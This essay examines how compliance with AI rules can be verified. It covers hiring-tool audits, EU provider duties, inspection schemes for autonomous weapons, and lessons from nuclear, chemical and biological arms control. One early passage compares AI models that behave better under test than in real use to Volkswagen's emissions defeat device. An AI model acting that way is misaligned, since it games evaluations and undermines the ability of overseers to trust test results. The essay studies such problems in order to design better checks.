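Nobody can check everything about AI applications, but authorities don't check everything about restaurants, cars or tax returns either. Inspectors take samples, penalties deter violations, and people who suffer harm can sue. These systems work tolerably well, and there is little reason to demand more of a chatbot that recommends recipes.

Tax collection shows that sampling is much more effective when a second party has independently reported the same facts. The American tax authority audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns. It estimates that people fail to report only about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. The number of returns audited explains little of this difference.

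New York had no such second party for hiring tools, but software vendors could fill that role. Most employers lease the software, so the vendor knows its customers. An agency that could demand customer lists would know which employers have the tool and could ask each of them how it uses the scores. That would shrink the null-compliance problem considerably, though not for an employer that pastes CVs into a general chatbot. A city would also find it hard to compel a vendor based in another state.

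Cars show how approval and sampling can work together. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions only while it was running. The cars passed, and the company sold them for years. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving a few cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. AI models that behave better in tests than in use pose the same problem for inspectors, and the obvious response is to check applications in real use.

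Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection, up to a point. A firm that gains G by breaking a rule, and faces a fine F with probability p, has a financial reason to comply if

p × F > G

The high-risk rules carry the same maximum fine as the rules for general-purpose models. Suppose compliance would cost a provider €200,000. If its turnover is €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million, and even a 1 per cent chance of the full fine is enough to deter it. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000, and the authority would need a two-in-three chance of catching it to deter it. Lost customers and lawsuits add to the cost of being caught, so a lower chance would be enough in practice. Deterrence is still weakest for small firms, which are also the hardest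 to find.

This style of enforcement also suits only harms that happen often and can be put right. A credit tool that treats one group unfairly will do so thousands of times, which gives a statistician plenty of data, and the lender can reassess the applications and compensate people. Somebody must also be able to see the harm. A customer with food poisoning knows that something went wrong, but a rejected job applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that it treated someone else better. The city's low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that hiring tools are fair. For harms like these, a regulator has to collect statistics itself instead of waiting for complaints.

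Sampling and penalties are not enough for rare, irreversible disasters. If an application helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, there may be no earlier, smaller cases to learn from. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so fines cannot match damage on that scale, and the person who misused the application may not care about penalties at all. Society has to prevent such harm through safeguards on the model, checks at the host and controls on the physical materials. Medicine falls in between, because errors are frequent enough to measure but a patient who dies cannot be compensated. This is a good reason to require approval before sale as well as monitoring afterwards.

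### Who should carry the duties

A biased hiring score can start at any of several companies. The developer may have trained the model on skewed text, the software firm may have written a poor scoring instruction, or the employer may have set a bad cut-off. New York City puts its duties on the employer, over whom it has power. But Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's system and training data. The employer therefore often cannot get the evidence it needs to prove compliance.

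The EU puts the heaviest duties on the provider, the firm that sells the finished system. A buyer can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or changing another system's purpose to a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank candidates might therefore take on these duties, perhaps without realising it. Giving the employer these duties is sensible in principle, because it chose the purpose, but an authority has almost no way to find such employers.

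One alternative is to make the model's developer control what its customers do, for example by refusing certain uses in its contracts and limiting fine-tuning. There are few developers to check, and they can cut off a customer's access, though they cannot do so once they have published the weights. They also know much less about lending than a bank does. The opposite approach is to leave downstream firms to ordinary liability law, which requires little of regulators but relies on victims being able to trace the harm. For most everyday risks, the EU's choice to make the system's maker responsible seems better than either, provided that the maker can get information from the model's developer. For dangerous capabilities, the developer has to take most of the responsibility, since no downstream firm can remove them from a hosted model.

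Gerchick and colleagues propose more modest duties that would make New York's audits checkable. Employers would submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Each audit would list, in machine-readable form, the tool's version number, the date the tool was first used and the period the audit's data covered. Old audits would stay online, whereas employers can now replace last year's results with this year's at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A central register would let the agency see immediately which employers had stopped reporting, though it would not reveal those that had never started.

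In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must give downstream firms documentation covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and, in general terms, training data. The developer can protect its trade secrets and does not have to test how the model rates CVs with women's names. A firm building a hiring tool must run that test itself and repeat it when the developer changes the model. Developers of open-weight models are mostly exempt from supplying this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but a firm that uses one can at least keep the version it tested. A national authority investigating a hiring tool can inspect the tool, but may have to ask the AI Office for facts about the underlying model.

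## Checking AI in weapons and other mobile devices

An authority investigating a hiring tool can order its maker to hand it over, but nobody can order a rival's air force to hand over an armed drone. The drone is also hard to check because its design is secret, it moves around, its owner may have thousands like it, and new software can change what it does in minutes. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

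How easily a weapons ban can be verified depends largely on what it bans. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observe that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew. They propose banning only weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, while allowing those that a person controls remotely. A permitted weapon and a banned one may then be the same machine. If a drone already finds, tracks and ranks targets while it waits for a "go" signal, changing one software setting may be enough to let it attack without the signal.

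Inspectors also have no instrument that detects this setting. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can validate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable method can reveal in advance what harm an AI system might do. Harack and colleagues examine four workarounds, based on a weapon's wiring, its computing power, the model installed in it and the record of its use.

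### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

A state could show that the AI in a weapon has no access to certain functions, such as firing. It would give the hardware design to an inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, who would examine a real device to confirm that the AI cannot fire it. The inspector would then have to repeat the check in some form for every device of that class.

It is technically possible now for inspectors to check a weapon's wiring, but they would also see a lot that has nothing to do with the rule. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to agree to such inspections. A method that let inspectors confirm the wiring without learning the rest of the design might change that, but such methods are still speculative.

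*AI Verification* (2021), Matthew Mittelsteadt's paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes limiting how much of a weapon's software inspectors have to see. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need all of it, since any unread part could hide a program that controls the gun. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, inspectors would open only the subsystems that matter to the rule, called "verification zones". The rest, called "quarantine zones", would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that each one contains AI.

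On a drone that must not fire without a human decision, the weapon-release system would be open and the fuel system closed. The inspector would read the release system's code and trace where its instructions come from. If any could come from a closed zone, the drone would fail the inspection. For the drone to pass, its designers could leave out the physical connection between the zones or send all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that inspectors can read. The checkpoint could let a navigation AI send coordinates but block it from giving the order to fire.

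Mittelsteadt concedes that current weapons are probably too interconnected for this, that checkpoints might slow them down, and that opening code to inspectors makes a weapon easier to hack. States would have to introduce the design gradually as they replaced old weapons. Even with better wiring, a state could evade the rule by having a computer at a distant base send the order to fire, which would look the same to the drone as an order from a person. The rule would still limit the weapon somewhat, because the drone would have to stay in contact with the base and an enemy could jam the link.

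### Hardware too weak for autonomy

A state could instead show that a weapon lacks the computing power, memory, internal data speed or electricity for full autonomy. Inspectors would identify the components and compare them with an agreed limit. They would not have to read any code but would still learn details that might suggest countermeasures. Harack and colleagues consider this approach technically possible too, but are again unsure whether states would tolerate it.

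Mittelsteadt suggests a quicker version, in which inspectors look for specialised AI chips and examine a weapon more closely if they find any. Ordinary processors can also run AI. Mittelsteadt accepts that they may be enough for a small drone, but argues that large drones need faster chips to react in time and that no army would build a multimillion-dollar autonomous weapon without them.

That leaves out cheap drones, which an army can buy in the largest numbers. A model with a billion weights takes up half a gigabyte at 4 bits per weight, so it fits in the memory of an ordinary phone, and a program that only recognises vehicles can be much smaller. A limit strict enough to exclude such a program would probably also rule out permitted functions, such as navigating by camera when an enemy jams satellite signals.

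### The approved model and the software update problem

If the rule concerns how a model behaves, the state has to show that a particular model complies and that the weapon runs that model. Tests of the model have the same weaknesses as tests of frontier models. Showing that the weapon runs it is difficult because the owner can make the device non-compliant with a software update after the inspector has left, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem.

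Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. If an army can update a thousand drones the night before an attack, a perfect inspection the month before does not meet that standard.

In the least speculative remedy, the state loads the approved model onto the weapon in a workshop that both sides have checked. The weapon encrypts the model with a key unique to its hardware, and the inspector records a hash of the encrypted model. Anyone who later examines the weapon, or perhaps its wreckage, can check the encrypted model against that hash without seeing the model itself. Harack and colleagues know of no such hardware or workshop, and very roughly estimate that several years of focused effort might produce them.

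Other remedies are further off or harder to accept. Chips could be built to run a model only with a licence, but no reliable licensing system for chips exists yet. Hardware could also tie one model permanently to one device. This would solve the update problem by preventing updates, but armies update their software often and would be reluctant to stop.

Mittelsteadt's simpler suggestion is to keep a hash of the open code and compare it at the next inspection, or to fit a device that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result. A new hash shows that somebody changed the code, but not whether the change broke a rule, so every routine update would need another inspection. The state being checked also owns the computer, so it might have the device hash a clean copy while a different program flies the drone. Broadcasts from the field could also reveal the drone's position. Mittelsteadt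 also considers scrambling the code so that inspectors could store and compare it but not understand it. According to DARPA, the US defence research agency, the best scrambling at the time took about a day to crack.

Inspectors might also monitor the electronics from outside. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, called Van Eck radiation, that vary with the code they run. A sensor attached to the weapon could learn the normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones. DARPA-funded researchers detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time with a nearly identical method.

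Weapons are a harder case because their emissions change as their circuits age, and radar jammers or power lines could disturb the readings. Harack and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the method would work against a state trying to defeat it. False alarms would also be a problem. If each sensor raised one per thousand flights, a fleet of 10,000 drones would produce about ten each time the whole fleet flew.

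Self-driving cars and delivery robots have a milder version of the same update problem. A regulator can require the maker to register the hash of every update, then check vehicles picked at random from the road. The maker has trade secrets to protect, but unlike a military, it need not worry that inspectors will use them to attack its devices. However, this separation between civilian and military devices may not last. Wan, Tefera and colleagues note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware, and someone who arms a delivery drone can also replace its software.

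### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They propose checking, after an attack, whether a person ordered it.

The operator's console would record what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record codes from physical keys that the operator and the responsible commander need to use the weapon. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" (a recorder whose hardware and software are open to examination) would hash the latest part of this record and add the time. The hash and the time would also go to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately log when the weapon fired. The state would keep the full records, while inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes worked.

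Suppose a drone destroys a lorry and another state alleges that no human was involved. The treaty organisation asks for the record of that attack. If the record matches its hash, and the console logged the command at 14:03:07 and the drone fired at 14:03:09, the attack probably followed a human order. If the drone's box logged a shot but no command, the state operating the drone would need to explain why.

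The hashes reveal nothing about tactics, and the state has to open a record only when the evidence justifies suspicion. But it must register all its remotely operated weapons and admit inspectors to its bases. Harack and colleagues write that keeping such logs requires only minor changes to how data move through the system and no speculative technology.

They think storing and judging the records is harder. A weapon that operates alone for months may not have room for them, and if the army stores them at a base, outsiders may doubt that they show what the weapon really did. Human judges would learn about the state's operations, staff and equipment. A computer could in principle apply the rules without showing anyone the data, but it is extremely hard to turn the laws of war into a program. If the state waited years before opening its records, they would be less sensitive and the system could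 still deter some misuse, though rivals would trust it less.

A matching record is also limited evidence of human control. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command, and that person may simply have approved what the machine proposed. Wan and colleagues describe a Tomahawk missile strike on 28 February 2026 that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and, according to Iranian authorities, killed 168 people. They cite an investigation that found the likely cause was old data in the Maven targeting system, which still classified the school as part of a military compound. In their account, the humans involved effectively deferred to the system. A glass box could have confirmed that a person ordered the strike. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to have enough information to identify civilians without relying on a machine's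 assessment, and a recording of what the operator saw might show whether they had it.

Records of past attacks cannot reveal an autonomous mode that a state is saving for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann recognise this risk, but argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they also propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store such weapons, and rely on national intelligence to find large secret programmes. This approach is reasonable for swarms that must be tested outdoors, but weaker if developers can do most of the testing in simulation.

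Harack and colleagues also consider chips that would enforce rules while the weapon is in use. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them in long-range missiles. Checking a rule about targets would take much more computation. The tests would also be on the device, where its owner could study them. An army is also unlikely to accept a weapon that may switch itself off in battle.

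### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be legally binding.

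Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating binding rules at once. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts the governments on that side, which Jurist describes as supporting binding rules or being open to negotiating them. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

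Press accounts of the conference describe a dispute over whether the rules should be binding, not over how to verify compliance. Harack and colleagues found that states in earlier talks favoured weak and very indirect verification. Each state generally sets up its own system to follow its own interpretation of the rules, and other states see almost nothing of how it works.

### National reviews instead of inspection

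There are good arguments for leaving these checks to national reviews and published procedures. Human control depends on training, orders and the time an operator has to decide, which an inspector can't find in a weapon's code. A government reviewing its own weapon can examine everything without revealing secrets to a rival. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review new weapons. States also regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann's examples include the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers.

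But armies need autonomy much more than they need blinding lasers, because it lets a drone keep fighting after an enemy has jammed its radio link. The temptation to cheat is therefore greater, and a rival cannot tell whether a secret review was honest. Even a government that follows its published procedure may allow very little human control. Gubrud and Altmann note that the US directive of the time required a human operator to select targets, but did not make clear whether the operator had to pick one out on a screen or could just say "go". Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control treaties had no oversight, and warn that under voluntary reporting "every state gives itself an A+".

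National reviews are more credible as protection against accidents, because no army wants its drones to attack its own troops. They do little to reassure a rival that fears a surprise attack. More inspection could help, but it could also expose military secrets (the transparency-security tradeoff). War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts, which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

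With narrower rules, states would have to open fewer weapons to inspection. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses, as long as the banned uses are clear and states can verify compliance.

A state could also make its own reviews more believable by adopting part of Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. It could require a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon and deposit the records' hashes with a neutral body. Harack and colleagues suggest sending such hashes in daily or weekly bundles, so that nobody can work out the size of the fleet. The state could decide later which records to open, but could no longer rewrite them.

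## How long arms control took to build its verification methods

The experts who start drafting rules on autonomous weapons in 2027 will have no proven way to check compliance. Negotiators on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons often began in the same position. Their history gives some idea of how long it might take to develop reliable verification methods for AI.

### Nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An explosion deep underground may be detectable from abroad only because it shakes the ground. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first fully contained underground test, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tonnes of TNT). When experts from East and West met in Geneva the following July to work out how to detect such tests, Rainier was the only one they had data from.

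*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) shows how little anyone knew about detecting underground nuclear tests at the time of the Rainier test. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's, and the experts accepted only one way to tell earthquakes from explosions. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. Western experts objected that a country could disguise a test by swapping a few wires in its own instruments.

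The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts, which its designer expected to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified earthquakes. The Soviet Union estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the United States estimated 100.

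Political talks began in October 1958. After more American tests that autumn, US officials judged the planned system weaker than the Geneva experts had thought. The U.S. Department of State's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* noted that the new estimates also came from a small sample of explosions.

By early 1963 the best-known disagreement was over the number of on-site inspections, with Nikita Khrushchev offering three a year and the United States asking for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. But the doubt was unusually large. In 1958 the two sides' estimates of how many events would need a visit had differed fivefold, a wider gap than the one between three and seven. The treaty signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere,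 in space and under water, but not underground.

By then the United States was funding the missing research. *VELA UNIFORM, THE NATION'S QUEST FOR BETTER DETECTION OF UNDERGROUND NUCLEAR EXPLOSIONS* describes a large research programme that began around 1960 under the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. During the 1960s, about 120 standardised seismograph stations opened around the world. Seismologists also learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing different kinds of wave, because an explosion produces much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than an earthquake of similar strength.

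Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s, about ten years after the Geneva conference, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the planned posts. With the posts, monitoring would have been about ten times better than the United States had demanded.

A comprehensive ban took almost three more decades, during which the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty only came into force in December 1990, after each country had let the other measure a test on its territory in 1988.

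Some scientists kept preparing for the full ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after a meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve little. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which met regularly for twenty years. Although there was no treaty to verify, the group designed an international system for exchanging seismic data and tested it worldwide in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Members first sent short bulletins by telex at 80 bits per second. By 1991 they were exchanging full recordings by satellite, about 3.1 megabytes a day.

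When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, its seismic network therefore already had a working prototype. The treaty also uses sensors for radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the expert group's work. The full monitoring network has 337 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). It has detected all of North Korea's declared tests, even though the treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so.

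### Missiles

To verify their first missile agreements, the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own intelligence rather than on inspectors. They mainly used satellites that could count missile silos.

This was not enough for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) traces the talks to NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits. The talks began in 1980, broke off in 1983 and resumed in 1985.

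The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report to the US Congress, describes the technical preparations. In late 1983, Sandia National Laboratories began studying how inspectors could monitor the perimeter and gates of a missile factory. In late 1986, the Pentagon asked Sandia to build a full-scale demonstration within three months. The Soviet Union was then dropping its decades-long opposition to inspectors on its soil, and the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. For the next 13 years, American inspectors checked every truck leaving a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

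The United States finished developing another instrument, a neutron detector, only after the treaty was signed. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors needed the detector to tell the missiles apart without opening the canister. It measured the neutrons coming out, and the host country could watch every measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* dates the agreement on how to use the detector to 21 December 1989, two years after the signing.

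Accounts differ on how well prepared the Americans were. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a case study by Toivanen, finds that the verification approaches existed before negotiators raised the topic, so they were available once the politics changed. It says this preparation became useful "only after a period of latency". The Office of Technology Assessment, however, says US agencies had sponsored relatively little outside research on inspections because the Soviet refusal to allow them had made them seem hopeless, and that researchers then had to catch up.

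Both accounts can be right. When the treaty was signed, the idea of monitoring a factory gate was four years old, but the neutron detector was unfinished. Livermore develops such technology, so it has some interest in showing that early research is useful, but the Sandia study fits Livermore's account.

The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles. The United States wanted to tag permitted mobile missiles so that inspectors could recognise illegal ones. Researchers developed a clear plastic paint containing reflective crystals, which settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. The United States was not ready to demonstrate the paint to the Soviets until December 1989, well into the talks. The Office of Technology Assessment complained that researchers had concentrated on the tag and its reader and neglected how inspectors would use tags to get the information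 they needed.

Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, call START's verification rules by far the most detailed up to that time, with a 74-page inspection protocol. But good verification methods could not keep the INF Treaty or New START in force once relations between the United States and Russia had broken down. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russian officials insisted that the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres (The Moscow Times, 2018). The treaty's commission could not settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. In 2022 Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons. That treaty expired in 2026 with nothing to replace it.

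### Civil nuclear material

Governments began discussing nuclear inspections almost as soon as the bomb existed. In 1946, the US Acheson–Lilienthal Report warned that inspections alone would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments remained free to exploit atomic energy. A UN commission debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure. It stopped functioning in 1949, the year the Soviet Union acquired its own bomb.

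The IAEA, founded in 1957, adopted its first inspection system in 1961, which initially covered only research reactors. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of all their civil nuclear material. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 provided for seals and cameras as well as measurements.

Scientific problems delayed the IAEA's inspection system much less than they delayed test monitoring. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, and obtaining them in weapons-grade form is the hardest step in making a bomb, so inspectors could concentrate on measuring the material. The system's main weakness was that inspectors looked mostly at sites that states had declared. Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon despite their visits, and the discovery of its programme after the 1991 Gulf War persuaded governments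 to strengthen the system. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to declare more places, including some with no nuclear material, and makes it easier for the IAEA to visit suspicious sites.

The IAEA still depends partly on tips. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Inspectors followed up and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

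### Chemical weapons

Talks on a chemical weapons treaty began in Geneva in 1969, and Finland started laboratory research on verification in the early 1970s. The United States submitted a draft treaty in 1984. Its 1990 budget included $14.5 million for verification work, which covered sampling methods, trial inspections and studies of how a state might cheat. That year, six years after the draft, several American laboratories also designed a complete system for verifying compliance with it. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it came into force in 1997.

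The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states can accept inspections of a large civilian industry. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as weapons stores. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection", which the suspected state cannot refuse. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that, in practice, states tend not to use such powers against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that AI inspections start automatically when monitoring detects an anomaly in computing, so that no state has to make the accusation.

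### The treaty without a verification system

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Members report on themselves and consult one another about suspicions. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large weapons programme, which defectors revealed. States later negotiated a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Daley also attributes the protocol's failure to disputes over defensive research and export controls.

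The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley summarises, offer an explanation based on two properties of a technology: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply it is integrated into the civilian economy. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with ordinary industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Inspectors therefore need more access to detect a violation, and that access puts more of the company's secrets at risk.

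*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START scored 58.69, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The scores rate a treaty's provisions, using weights the researchers chose, and do not measure how many cheats inspectors would catch. But they show that states have not reserved the strictest verification for the most dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues think political conditions better explain the cases where strictness does not match danger. The highest scores mostly went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason and equal ability to demand a lot from each other.

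Some downstream AI closely resembles biological weapons as a verification problem. Someone with a small sample of bacteria can grow more, just as someone with a file of model weights can copy it, so inspectors cannot account for the total quantity as they do with uranium. Fine-tuning, like fermentation, also uses equipment with many innocent purposes. The prospects for verifying a ban on dangerous modifications to open-weight models therefore look about as poor as those for biological weapons.

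Other applications have much less in common with it. Hosted tools depend on data centres that a verifier could monitor, while the world's fermenters don't depend on any central facility. The convention's history is more relevant to AI in weapons, where states refuse access, than to ordinary commercial software, whose makers and users must answer to a regulator.

This case also doesn't show that biological verification is impossible, because states never installed a system and saw it fail. Better research might have made the protocol less intrusive, although the objections about export controls would have remained.

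### How well the finished systems worked

Baker (2023) reviewed the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* before leading the work on the six layers of AI verification. The review covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. These systems are, respectively, IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF and START treaties, and the test-ban sensor network.

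The IAEA's older, weaker safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although in every case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

The good record is limited evidence, because by Baker's count the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A system that catches only 37 per cent of attempts would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record over three attempts cannot rule out a rather poor detector. The record also omits any violation that nobody found. Still, few large violations are likely to remain hidden, because several rich and hostile states had decades to learn about each other's secrets through spies and defectors.

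Baker also found that every strong system followed a weaker one. The IAEA progressed from research reactors to all civil nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A plausible reason is that officials could learn that inspections were tolerable while less was at stake, and each new agreement could build on existing legal powers, though the sequence doesn't prove that the early versions were necessary. Iraq's near success then gave governments a reason to close a gap they had left open for two decades.

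Baker is fairly optimistic about frontier AI, concluding from this that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. For instance, the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. The preparation would consist of developing secure and affordable methods for inspecting chips without exposing what they compute, and setting up a limited first system whose powers could expand quickly. Baker's argument assumes that training needs thousands of specialised chips, so it gives little reason for optimism about applications that run elsewhere.

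### Science or politics?

The table compares the dates. The last column is a judgement, because several causes usually operated together.

| What inspectors or sensors check | Research or design began | Treaty or protocol | Years | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests | 1958 | 1996 | 38 | Science for about ten years, then mostly politics |
| Missiles leaving a factory | 1983 | 1987 | 4 | Soviet refusal to admit inspectors |
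| All declared civil nuclear material | 1946 | 1972 | 26 | Politics |
| Undeclared nuclear sites | 1991 | 1997 | 6 | No serious effort until Iraq's programme came to light |
| Chemical weapons and plants | Early 1970s | 1993 | About 20 | Mostly politics; late work on the system as a whole |
| Biological weapons | 1990s | None | – | Dual-use technology and politics |

Technical work alone seems to have taken between one and ten years. A US government report quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment gives a similar range: within a year to meet an urgent need if the underlying technology existed, one to three years to adapt nearly complete research, and about three to ten years to develop something new. The longer delays in the table occurred because governments did not want an agreement or would not accept the access it required.

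For test bans, the two causes are hard to separate because each made the other worse. Richards and Zavales complain that governments asked technical experts whether a monitoring system was good enough, which is ultimately a political question. Because the data were poor, politicians could choose from a wide range of answers. One real problem was "decoupling", in which a state muffles a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban could assume that this was easy, while supporters could emphasise how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and keep it secret. Daley takes this example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification.

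Politics also sped up the development of seismology, which only a few dozen institutions practised before 1958. Governments began to fund it generously when they could not agree on a test ban and wanted to know about each other's explosions.

Politics could also change so fast that policymakers needed equipment sooner than a new research programme could supply it, as happened in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union had refused extensive inspections for decades, but in 1986 it accepted inspections of military exercises, and by July 1987 it had agreed in principle to inspections of missile sites. American inspectors observed their first Soviet exercise, with 16,500 troops and 425 tanks, that August.

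### Why agreements are rare

Coe and Vaynman use the transparency-security tradeoff to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms. If one state needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both would prefer to spend less on weapons.

Technology can narrow this gap by letting states observe what they need to from outside, as satellites did for missile silos and seismographs did for large nuclear tests. The gap is widest when inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together, such as a data centre that serves both civilian customers and an army.

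Better instruments can also make the problem worse. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman criticises recent work on new verification technology for focusing almost entirely on the gain in transparency and overlooking the added security risk. Daley develops this into three warnings about AI, using a hypothetical agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size.

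The tradeoff applies to computing too, because records of chips and their workloads could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley also warns that AI tools for analysing the evidence will extract more from it than the parties intended. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools. Gallagher warns that governments decide how much verification is enough, whatever the instruments can detect. Opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

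Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. When limited access leads domestic critics to demand stricter checks, those checks increase the fear of spying, which makes states limit access further.

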